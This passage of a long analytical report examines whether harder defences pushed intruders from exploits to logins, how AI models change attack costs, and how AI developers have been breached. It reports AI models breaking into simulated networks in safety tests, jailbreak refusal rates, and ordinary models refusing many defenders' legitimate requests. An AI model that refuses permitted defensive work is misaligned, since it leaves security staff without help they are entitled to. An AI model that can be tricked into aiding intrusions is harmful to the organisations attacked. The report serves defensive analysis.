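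## Did harder defenses cause the change?

Harder defenses did change what attackers do, but mostly not by driving them from exploiting software to logging in. When Microsoft blocked macros in Office files from the internet, criminals quickly switched to other malicious attachments. The spread of EDR probably pushed some intruders toward logins and others toward firewalls and servers where EDR can't run. MFA gave password thieves a reason to steal session tokens instead. None of these cases shows intruders giving up on software flaws because the flaws had become too hard to exploit. Companies also fixed known flaws more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

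The four tests for displacement are whether attackers changed methods after defenses hardened, whether they changed most where defenses hardened most, whether the new method grew in absolute numbers, and whether something else explains the timing better.

### Blocked macros and new attachments

A macro is a small program stored inside a Word or Excel file. Criminals used to email files with malicious macros and persuade the reader to enable them, which took one click. Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What It Means* reports that, for files from the internet, Microsoft replaced the button that enabled macros with a link to an article about the dangers. Microsoft announced the blocking of XL4 macros, which work only in Excel, in October 2021, and of VBA macros, which work across Office, in February 2022. It planned to start blocking VBA macros in early April.

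*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security vendor Proofpoint, compared criminals' email campaigns in October 2021 and June 2022. Macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66%. Campaigns that used container files (such as ISO or RAR files, which hold other files) or Windows shortcuts (which can start a program when clicked) rose by nearly 175%. Shortcut campaigns alone grew almost 18-fold, presumably from a very low starting point.

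The new attachments got around the check that Microsoft had added. Windows puts a hidden label, called the Mark of the Web, on files that come from the internet, and Office blocks macros in files with that label. If a criminal puts a spreadsheet inside a container, the container gets the label but the spreadsheet doesn't. Office then shows the old button for enabling macros, which the reader still has to click. A container can also hold a shortcut or a program that needs no macro.

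This case does well on the tests, and the new method grew in absolute numbers. Dataconomy (2022), a technology news site, reported that campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 to slightly more than 21, and Computer Weekly (2022) reported that campaigns with container files rose from about 70 to nearly 200. Container-file campaigns therefore increased by more than 120, while VBA campaigns fell by roughly 50. Some of the extra campaigns may have replaced ones that used XL4 macros, which the VBA count leaves out, but criminals were probably also sending more campaigns overall.

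At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcuts after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 groups that used ISO files began after January. Some of them must have switched before the April change reached anyone, which slightly complicates the case that harder defenses caused the switch. But attackers could have read Microsoft's earlier announcements, so it seems fair to measure from the announcements instead.

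The security firm Outflank had demonstrated the container trick in 2020, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, so the arrival of a new and easier method doesn't explain the timing. Criminals could have used it widely for more than a year, but had little reason to while one click still enabled a macro. One gang's activity distorted the figures but doesn't explain the change either. XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, when the gang behind the Emotet malware became busier, and fell in April, when it went quiet.

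Proofpoint correctly predicted that criminals would abandon macros, but it also expected many of them to switch to XLL files, a type of Excel add-in, and the use of those files grew only slightly.

The evidence for displacement is strong here, but the measurements end in June 2022, just before Microsoft briefly suspended the change and then resumed it, so they cover only the first response. They also count campaigns, not infections. If fewer recipients fell for the new attachments than for the old ones, the change protected people even though criminals adapted.

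The case gives little support to the claim that attackers now log in, because most of these criminals replaced one way of delivering malware with another.

### Email filters and phone calls

The decline of email phishing looks like a closer match, because voice phishing, which seems to have replaced it, often seeks a login. In Mandiant's investigations, the share of intrusions that began with email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, when voice phishing reached 11%. Mandiant writes that email phishing fell as automated controls improved and that attackers turned to voice calls instead.

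Mandiant's explanation makes sense, because a filter can check an email for a bad link or attachment before anyone sees it but can't check a call to an employee's phone. But Mandiant doesn't compare the decline with any measure of how much the filters improved, so its explanation is an informed opinion from people who investigate these cases.

Verizon's figures don't show the same change. Phishing was the starting point for 16% of breaches in each of its last two editions, and pretexting stayed at about the same level. Definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Verizon's phishing category includes text messages, so a move from email to texts would not lower it. Mandiant also refined its categories for 2025, so relabeling may explain some of its drop from 14% to 6%, but it wouldn't explain the earlier fall from 22% to 14%.

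Mandiant and Verizon may also be describing different victims. If Mandiant's clients are larger and have better filters than the average company in Verizon's data, email phishing fell most where defenses were strongest, as displacement predicts. Neither report compares companies by the quality of their filters, so the reports can't confirm this.

Mandiant's regional figures allow a rougher comparison. In the Americas, email phishing fell from 16% to 5% in a year, and voice phishing ranked second at 14%. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, email phishing still accounted for 12%, and voice phishing wasn't in the top three, so it was at 9% or less. Voice phishing was therefore more common in the Americas, where email phishing had dropped. That fits displacement, but the same pattern would appear if the few groups behind most of the calls preferred American targets.

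Criminals still use email. CrowdStrike recorded 141% more spam in 2025 than in 2024. Spam is not the same as phishing, but the increase suggests that many senders responded to better filters by sending more. If so, filters may have reduced the number of successful emails without causing most senders to switch to phone calls.

Attackers have at least two other reasons to call. First, calls may work better than email. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, which companies run to train their staff, the median success rate was 1.4% by email and close to 2% by phone call or text message. The difference is uncertain because the data included only 35 phone-based campaigns. Second, a caller can ask a help desk to reset an employee's MFA settings. Attackers do this to get past the login system, which they would need to do even if the company had no email filter.

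Filters probably made email a less effective way to break into the companies that hire Mandiant. The evidence that this caused the rise in voice phishing is weak, because the two datasets conflict and MFA explains the calls to help desks at least as well.

### EDR and the machines it doesn't cover

EDR made laptops and ordinary servers riskier for intruders to use. CrowdStrike reports that ransomware crews responded with methods that avoid monitored machines. They phone employees to get in, steal data from cloud services, and often encrypt only the VMware ESXi hosts that run virtual servers. The phone calls and cloud thefts rely on real accounts, so of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that better technical defenses lead more attackers to log in.

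Other crews used unmonitored machines without changing much else. A crew called PUNK SPIDER carried out 198 intrusions in 2025, more than any other ransomware group CrowdStrike tracked. It often runs its Akira ransomware on a machine without EDR and encrypts files on monitored machines through shared network folders, so the monitored machines never run the ransomware. CrowdStrike cites a case from another company in which the crew ran Akira on an unpatched webcam.

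Another crew, BLOCKADE SPIDER, used a stolen single sign-on account to get into the victim's EDR controls. It found a rule that made EDR ignore certain users' activity in one folder and extended the rule to everyone, which gave the crew a safe place to keep malware.

Spies moved further toward exploits. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions at American law firms, technology companies and their suppliers, and attributes them to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders installed a back door called BRICKSTORM on network appliances that can't run EDR, and stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

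The intruders usually moved from an appliance to VMware's vCenter, which controls a company's virtual servers. They logged in with real passwords, which the malware on the appliance had probably captured. In at least two cases they used vCenter to copy entire virtual servers, including the ones that store everybody's passwords. Those servers probably had security software installed, but the intruders read the copies as files without switching them on, so the security software in the copies never ran.

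Intrusions using BRICKSTORM are hard to classify as either breaking in or logging in. In at least one case, the intruders got in through a zero-day, then used malware, and then used real accounts. EDR on the company's laptops might have recorded very little, and what it did record could have looked malware-free, while a back door ran for a year on a machine next to the firewall. A Windows version of BRICKSTORM exists, but Yoder and colleagues never saw it in an investigation. This suggests the intruders deliberately chose unmonitored machines, since EDR is most common on Windows machines.

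Figures on edge devices point the same way but are harder to interpret. CrowdStrike reports in one place that 40% of the vulnerabilities China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in edge devices, and in another that edge devices were the target in 40% of the cases where such a group exploited a vulnerability. These two shares could be very different, because intruders can use one vulnerability against many companies. CrowdStrike also gives no figure for earlier years, so the 40% doesn't show whether these groups had shifted toward edge devices.

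Network devices were among the targets in 5% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 1.5% under the same definition a year earlier. The share for laptops, phones and other user devices fell from 8% to 5%. Attackers seem to have moved from machines that can run EDR toward machines that usually can't, though some of the change may have occurred because Verizon collected more data on mass campaigns.

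Attackers also have reasons unrelated to EDR for targeting edge devices. These devices are exposed to the internet, a flaw in one often gives immediate control, and companies are slow to update them because an update can interrupt everybody's work. Attackers might have turned to them even without EDR. EDR also spread gradually, so there is no single date to use for a before-and-after comparison.

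There is good evidence that EDR affects which machines intruders use once they are inside a network. The same intruder in the same network avoids the monitored machines and works on the others, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as this subject offers. The evidence that EDR changed how intruders first get in is moderate at best. Where it did, some intruders switched to logins and others to exploits, so EDR can't explain a general shift from one to the other.

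Better detection may well have made one well-known hacking tool too risky to use, but intruders had plenty of other malware to choose from. BEACON, the part of the Cobalt Strike toolkit that controls a victim's computer, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. But the number of malware families Mandiant found across its investigations rose from 205 in 2024 to 224 in 2025.

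### MFA and stolen tokens

MFA makes a stolen password much less useful, which gives attackers a reason to steal session tokens and OAuth tokens, since these work without the second step. Mandiant reports that in 2025 some groups put more effort into stealing session cookies and refresh tokens than into guessing passwords. The tokens often keep working after the user has logged out.

Mandiant also describes a shift toward "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that programs use to connect to each other. MFA doesn't cover these. Intruders searched stolen code for keys developers had left in it, and found that many had far more permissions than they needed. For example, an integration meant only to read logs might also be able to delete stored data.

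The strongest evidence for displacement here is that attackers call help desks to have a new phone registered for MFA. The call takes effort and adds risk, and they would have no reason to make it if the password alone still worked. Attacks on edge devices are weaker evidence, because those devices would be worth attacking even if EDR didn't exist.

The statistical evidence is much weaker, because neither Mandiant nor Verizon publishes a yearly count of token thefts that could be compared with the spread of MFA. Tokens also became more valuable as companies connected more cloud services to each other, since each connection needs a token. The Drift thefts depended on hundreds of companies having linked a chatbot to their customer records, and an intruder would have wanted those tokens even if the companies had not used MFA.

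MFA coverage also has many gaps, so some attackers have no reason to change. Verizon found that only 23% of the suppliers it examined had fixed every case of missing or badly configured MFA on their cloud accounts. In another dataset, 37% of organizations had an administrator account without MFA on a service that rents out servers and storage. The figure was only 14% for Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had suffered a wave of thefts through stolen accounts. Verizon infers that most Snowflake customers learned from the thefts.

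If displacement occurred, thieves would then have moved on from Snowflake. The large data thefts of 2025 did hit Salesforce customers, through approved applications and stolen tokens that MFA doesn't check, so the order of events fits displacement. But the 14% is a single measurement, and Verizon doesn't show that the same thieves were involved or that fewer attacks on Snowflake succeeded.

MFA therefore probably pushed some attackers from stealing passwords to stealing tokens and tricking help desks, though nobody has measured how many. Because these attackers still log in, the shift helps explain why their logins looked different in 2025 than in 2015, but not why anyone would stop using exploits.

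If anything, MFA should push attackers toward exploiting software, because harder logins make software flaws relatively more attractive. Stolen credentials have lost ground to exploits in Verizon's data since 2022. The explanation that intruders break in because logins have become harder would fit those figures better than the slogan does. But it would need to pass the same four tests, and it can't pass them either without yearly figures on who uses MFA.

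### Did software become harder to exploit?

Hardened software can explain the shift toward logins only if software has in fact become harder to break into. The best data on this concerns known flaws, and it is discouraging. The American cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Verizon checked how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the ones in their own systems.

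| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed everywhere in the organization | 38% | 26% |
| Fixed on some machines | 50% | 58% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws in the median organization | 11 | 16 |

Much of the decline occurred because the number of these flaws grew faster than organizations' capacity to fix them. As the last row shows, organizations had almost 50% more of them to deal with. They fixed 63.7 million instances before the flaws appeared on CISA's list, up from 48.9 million in 2024.

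A longer series from one of Verizon's partners shows that patching improved for a while. The share of vulnerability instances still open four weeks after detection fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2024, exploits rose from 5% to 20% of the first steps in the breaches Verizon studied. Their share should have fallen if faster patching drives intruders to log in.

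One reason may be that faster patching doesn't help against an attack that comes before the patch. Mandiant calculates that the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers, on average, used the flaw before a patch existed.

Patching can still help when the average is minus seven days. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches are released and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, but a company that patched within four days would have avoided nine of the ten. Few companies are that fast. CrowdStrike saw two China-linked groups exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, two days after its disclosure. A company that took the median 43 days to patch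 would have been exposed for about six weeks.

Attackers don't seem to have given up old flaws for new ones. Verizon looked at 991 flaws on CISA's list with recent signs of exploitation and found that attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day. About 80% of the flaws in that half dated from before 2024. This makes the shrinking delay weaker evidence of hardening. Prompt patching could shorten the delay by reducing the value of old flaws, which would force attackers to find new ones or move faster, but attackers were adding new flaws to a stock of old ones that still worked.

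CISA's list contains only flaws that somebody has exploited, so these figures leave out any browser or phone that better programming has made so secure that attackers give up on it. Some software has almost certainly become harder to attack, and Microsoft's change to macros is one example. But the slogan is about intruders' options in general, and an intruder needs only one weak product among all those a company uses. For the products companies expose to the internet, the evidence since 2022 is mostly against the premise.

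### Other reasons for more logins

Attackers now log in more often in some settings, such as cloud services, even though stolen credentials have become a less common first step in intrusions overall. At least four things other than hardening could have caused an increase.

The most important alternative explanation is probably the move to cloud services. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both years, attackers use exploits in 40% of intrusions into companies' own servers and logins in 20%. In intrusions into cloud services, they use exploits in 10% and logins in 60%. The only change is that companies move data to the cloud, which raises the cloud's share of intrusions from 10% to 50%.

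| | Intrusions | Exploits | Logins | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: own servers | 90 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Year 1: cloud | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| **Year 1: total** | **100** | **37** | **24** | **39** |
| Year 2: own servers | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Year 2: cloud | 50 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| **Year 2: total** | **100** | **25** | **40** | **35** |

Logins rise from 24% to 40% of intrusions and overtake exploits. A security company with this data could truthfully announce that intruders had stopped breaking in and started logging in, although nothing had changed within either the cloud or the server environment. The number of logins also rises, from 24 to 40, so absolute counts wouldn't reveal this. To see what happened, we would have to compare the two years separately for cloud intrusions and server intrusions.

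CrowdStrike's real figures are a little like this. Valid accounts kept the same share of cloud incidents while cloud intrusions became more common. If the two figures cover similar cases, the number of cloud intrusions through valid accounts grew by about a third without any change in attackers' preferences.

Moving to the cloud is arguably a form of hardening too. An intruder who used to exploit a company's mail server now has to steal an employee's login to read the same email, and that would be displacement. But the company may have moved to save money, not to improve its security. Totals like those in the table also can't show whether the same intruders changed method or whether different criminals, who had always preferred logins, found more to steal.

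Cheap stolen credentials could also explain the change. Infostealers and data leaks produce so many passwords that an intruder might buy one because it costs less than finding a flaw, regardless of how secure the company's software is. Prices could help to separate this explanation from displacement. They should rise if hardening drove intruders to logins, because demand would grow, and fall if thieves were simply stealing more passwords.

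The price data is too thin to settle the question. Verizon gives a single median price of about $700 for an ordinary account, not a yearly series. CrowdStrike's index of criminal markets shows that the average price of an infostealer rose by 10.8% in 2025, which may reflect growing demand. But one infostealer can collect thousands of passwords, so the price of each password could fall even as the price of the tool rises.

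Access brokers may have changed intruders' methods simply by making crime more specialized. A ransomware crew that buys access doesn't need to know how to write an exploit. Mandiant found that the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so the two must have arranged this beforehand. This looks like a supply chain becoming more efficient. Better defenses might have encouraged that, but the profit motive would have encouraged it even without them.

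Finally, defenders may have become better at noticing attackers' logins. Companies collect more records from their login systems and cloud services than they used to, so an attack that would have gone unrecorded in 2018 could appear in the 2025 figures. Mandiant found that victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier, but it doesn't say how much of the improvement came from login records.

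Poor records can also make an exploit look like a login. Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the BRICKSTORM intruders first got in, because the victims had deleted their logs long before anyone noticed the intrusion. CrowdStrike similarly could not determine whether a group that broke into one brand of VPN device for more than two years had exploited a flaw or used already compromised accounts. In such cases, the earliest surviving evidence may be of an intruder logging in to a server with a real password. Mandiant would typically count that as stolen credentials, even if the intruder had taken the password from a firewall they had exploited a year earlier.

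## Will AI make exploits or stolen logins the cheaper route?

AI is making both routes cheaper. Evidence from 2026 shows that the cost of finding and using software flaws has fallen steeply, but there is much less evidence about the cost of deceiving people. Exploits may not stay ahead, because software makers can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first, and companies are giving AI agents accounts and keys that intruders can steal.

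### What lower prices would do

The table uses the earlier weakest-link model, in which an intruder takes the cheapest open route, but changes the made-up costs in the worked example.

| | Exploiting a flaw | Deceiving the help desk | Cheaper route | Data worth stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 6 | Exploit | Worth more than 3 |
| AI halves both costs | 1.5 | 3 | Exploit | Worth more than 1.5 |
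| AI helps mostly with deception | 2.5 | 2 | Login | Worth more than 2 |
| AI halves both costs, but software makers also use it to fix flaws | 5 | 3 | Login | Worth more than 3 |

If AI halves the cost of both exploits and stolen logins, intruders keep using exploits but attack more companies, because data worth 2 becomes worth stealing. A chart of entry routes would not show this increase, since each route's share would stay the same.

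Only the last row fits the slogan about logging in. In that scenario, software makers fix so many flaws that finding a usable one costs more than it did before AI, so intruders log in instead. The outcome depends on whether the cost of exploits or stolen logins falls faster, and on how quickly defenders respond.

### What 793 banned users wanted

Some of the most direct evidence of what attackers want from AI comes from users whom Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious hacking. Verizon worked with Anthropic to classify the activity of 793 such users between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques they sought help with for getting into systems, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%.

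These are shares of 837 recorded techniques, not of users or attacks, so they amount to roughly 370 cases of phishing and 270 of exploitation. Getting in was a small part of the help users sought. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and most of the activity concerned other stages of an attack, such as writing and hiding malware.

Phishing started 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. That share should have grown if AI had made phishing much more effective, so Verizon infers that AI may not be raising the success rate against organizations. AI might help a criminal with poor English write a passable email without making the email good enough to fool more employees. Fraud against individuals may have become more successful, but Verizon doesn't measure that.

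Other possible explanations are that criminals used AI to save themselves work rather than to send more or better emails, or that email filters improved as quickly as the emails did.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer version of the study, analyzes 832 accounts up to March 2026. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had enough detail to classify, so it leaves out anyone who avoided detection, used another company's model or ran a model on their own computer. It can show what some attackers try to do with AI, but not how often they succeed or how many attackers use AI at all.

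It may also understate phishing, because a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks like office work, unlike a request for code that breaks into a server.

Phishing fell by 8.6% in the Anthropic data between the first and second halves of the year, while searching for accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move toward live operations inside networks, although they concede that better detection may have contributed. The share could have risen for that reason even if such users did not become more common.

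AI mostly helped attackers with familiar methods. Verizon found 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools that already used the median technique. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. During this period, AI seems mostly to have made known methods quicker and easier to use, including for people who could not have managed them alone.

### AI-written messages and cloned voices

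Criminals are using AI to write phishing emails. Verizon reported in its previous edition that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. In its account of a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that attackers can also use AI to produce fake websites and impersonations at scale, and to tailor them to what they learn about a company's staff. The account doesn't measure how many more people fall for these attacks when AI is used.

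A good test would randomly assign similar employees to receive either AI-written or human-written messages and count how many in each group gave up their passwords. In Verizon's data, simulated attacks by phone and text worked better than those by email, but this isn't evidence that AI-written messages or cloned voices work better, because the data didn't compare AI with human authors.

Better-written phishing emails may have only a limited effect, because they still have to get past email filters, and any stolen password still has to get past MFA. Okta's IP address restrictions blocked the stolen Drift token, and would have done so however the intruder had obtained it.

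Voice cloning may not help these intrusions much. UNC6040's callers posed as IT support, and Scattered Spider's callers posed as employees to help desks. In a large company, the person answering often doesn't know what the caller should sound like, so a stranger's voice is good enough. A clone would help more with impersonating someone the victim knows, such as her manager.

The larger change could come from AI that holds the whole conversation. Live calls currently take a criminal's time, which limits how many one person can make in a day. Software that could improvise as well as a skilled caller would remove that limit. Verizon's figure for pretexting, 6% of first steps, doesn't separate AI callers from human ones, so it can't show whether this has begun.

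### Models that find software flaws

The strongest flaw-finding models came too late to have caused the rise of exploitation to 31% of first steps, because Verizon's data ends in October 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Earlier models may have helped some attackers write exploits, as the banned accounts suggest, but nobody has established that AI caused the rise.

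Progress was fast both before and after that. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold a year. AISI measures length by how long human experts need to complete a task. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold a year.

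Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware, including the discovery of flaws that nobody knew about:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model succeeded at least twice as often as the older one at every difficulty level except the hardest, where neither succeeded. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or that there were few challenges. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two zero-days unaided and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

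In December 2026, AISI published the results of a harder test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The target was a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no intentionally planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median cost of model usage was under $500 for each model.

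A criminal would probably pay more, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result also isn't evidence about exploits alone, since a route through a company network can include stolen passwords and carelessly set permissions as well as software flaws.

Safeguards make it harder to use AI for an attack, but not impossible. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's tests, Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might close the account before one succeeds.

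An attacker can also wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI found in 2025 that these models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on security tasks, and measured a smaller gap in 2026. It cautioned that this couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made.

### What has reached real networks

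In the autumn of 2026, AI had produced a large number of software fixes, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

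Three weeks later the same agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes intruders using tools that let an AI model run an attack and that were built for companies to test their own defenses. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The reported rise is compatible with the agency's earlier statement, because some of these intruders may have been using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Martin doesn't say how many incidents there were.

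The agency saw no new weaknesses among those the intruders used, but AI made the search for them faster and more thorough. The agency warned that AI could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Using such a key is logging in, so faster searching helps with logins as well as exploits.

AI models that can find new flaws can often break in without them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that most of them used basic methods, including reusing exposed credentials. As in the weakest-link model, the route in may depend more on what a company has left exposed than on what the attacker does best.

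AI may also bring old flaws back into use by reducing the work attackers must do. Verizon modeled six years of activity against about 1,000 known flaws and found that the longer attackers leave a flaw alone, the much less likely they are to return to it. After a year without exploitation, the risk was about the same as if nobody had ever exploited the flaw. Verizon attributes this to the effort of maintaining exploits and scanning for targets, which limits how many flaws attackers can work on at once, and warns that AI could remove that limit. That would make it riskier for companies to postpone fixing dormant flaws.

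### Logins that belong to AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by answering email or updating customer records. It needs an account, key or token for each service. If it works overnight, nobody is there to approve an MFA request, so its token has to work without one. Companies may also give an agent broad permissions because they don't know in advance what it will need. An intruder who steals the token gets those permissions without having to trick the model.

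In the Drift thefts, an intruder used a chatbot's tokens to read customer records. Verizon treats the case as a supplier breach and doesn't call Drift an AI agent. The theft would have worked with any connected application, but an AI agent that reads customer records needs the same kind of access, which an intruder could misuse in the same way. Verizon advises companies to pay special attention to service and machine accounts, because attackers will probably use them as AI agents become more common.

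Companies are slow to fix such accounts. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to correct half of the cases of weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud systems run by suppliers, compared with about one month for half of the MFA problems. The first figure comes from a sample of only 354, compared with 7,513 for MFA. Still, the difference makes sense, because it's easy to check whether MFA is on but hard to decide which of hundreds of permissions a program needs, as companies must do for every new agent.

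Employees also create AI accounts that their employers don't control. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that didn't belong to the company. An employer can't require MFA on a personal account or shut it off after a theft. When employees broke company rules by sending data to outside AI services, they most often sent source code, which sometimes contains keys. Someone who stole an employee's personal AI login might therefore find keys to the employer's systems in the chat history.

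Access to AI is itself worth stealing. Martin reported that Britain's cyber agency attributes the low cost of AI-run attacks partly to illegal resellers of model access. In CrowdStrike's experiment with bait credentials, a thief tried to use them to run Claude in the company's cloud account. A stolen login can therefore give an attacker AI to search for software flaws at the victim's expense.

### AI on the defenders' side

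The best argument that AI will eventually make exploits more expensive is that a software maker can use it to search its own code for flaws before attackers do. One fix can then protect every customer who installs it.

Verizon found that 89% of organizations had to patch actively exploited memory-safety flaws, a type of programming error for which exploitation methods have been public since 1996. Even companies with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to fix half of these flaws in their own code. AI that suggests reliable fixes could shorten that time considerably, and the record number of patches in 2026 suggests that this work has started.

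AI developers are also trying to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions. Ordinary models had refused requests from many defenders, because a request to test one's own server for flaws can look just like a request to attack someone else's.

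But a patch protects only the companies that install it, and in every year Verizon measured, at least 60% of known exploited flaws were still open a week after detection. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it. A surge of patches for flaws found by AI could make companies that patch slowly easier to break into for a while, even as the software improves. Verizon advises companies to prepare for many more patches and to expose fewer systems to the internet.

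AI should also help defenders notice odd logins. A model that read all the separate alerts from the AI-run intrusion that Elastic investigated might have connected them within minutes. Britain's cyber agency said the AI-run attacks of autumn 2026 were noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

The agency's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough, Martin reported. Part of the reason is probably that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose AI fails against one company can try another, but a defender whose AI wrongly locks 500 employees out of their accounts stops the business from working.

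If automatic patching becomes reliable, cloud services will probably benefit first, because the provider installs the fixes. Exploits are already rare there, so intruders would have even more reason to target accounts. But companies that run their own servers and patch slowly would have more known flaws to fix, and attackers would need less skill to exploit them.

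## How have AI developers and chip companies been breached?

In the public cases with a known entry route, intruders have mostly reached AI developers through suppliers: a poisoned software package, a data vendor or a contractor's access. Two break-ins relied on flaws in the developers' own systems, but security researchers carried out one and OpenAI's own models, during a test, carried out the other. No public case shows that an intruder has stolen the weights of a frontier model. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.)

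The table groups twelve cases by whether the intruder got into the company directly, got in through a vendor or already worked there. It leaves out accidents, such as the exposure of Anthropic source code in early 2026, which the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) describes as a leak, not a hack.

| Case | Entry route | Malware | What the intruder got | Source of the account |
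|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | | | | |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Not published | No ransomware; otherwise unknown | Employee credentials, proprietary information | Company statement, hackers' claims |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Not published | Unknown | Staff discussions of technology | News reports |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Not published | Unknown | Possibly some users' stored keys | Company statement |
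| OpenAI, May 2026 | Poisoned package | Yes | A limited number of credentials | Detailed company account |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Poisoned package | Yes | Some code; the amount is in dispute | Company statements, hackers' claims |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Software flaws | Yes | Internal datasets, credentials | Detailed company account, OpenAI's admission |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Software flaws | None reported | Control of employees' ChatGPT accounts | Researchers' account, news reports |
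| **Vendor** | | | | |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Deceptive text messages | Unknown | Contact details of OpenAI customers | Statements by both companies |
| Mercor, 2026 | Poisoned package | Yes | Possibly details of customers' AI projects | Company confirmation, hackers' claims |
| Anthropic vendor, 2026 | A contractor's access | None reported | Use of an unreleased model | News reports; Anthropic confirmed an investigation |
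| **Insider** | | | | |
| Google engineer, charged in 2024 | His job | None reported | More than 500 confidential files | Prosecutors' allegations |
| OpenAI engineer, charged in 2026 | His job | None reported | Possibly recordings of meetings | Prosecutors' allegations |

### Three cases with no published route

The best-known breach of a chip company happened in February 2022, when the extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken about a terabyte of data from Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, and said it had no evidence of ransomware. It did not say how the intruder got in. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes Lapsus$ as known for tricking people out of their logins, so it is reasonable to guess from the group's habits that it used a stolen login at Nvidia.

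In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker is not thought to have reached algorithms, training data or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but it didn't tell the public because no customer or partner data was involved and the hacker appeared to be an individual with no government ties. The public learned of it from news reports the following year.

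Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced in 2024 that someone might have accessed "secrets" in its Spaces service. These are keys and tokens that customers store so their applications can use other services. Hugging Face revoked some of the tokens but did not say publicly how an intruder might have got in.

### OpenAI and Mistral: malware in a shared package

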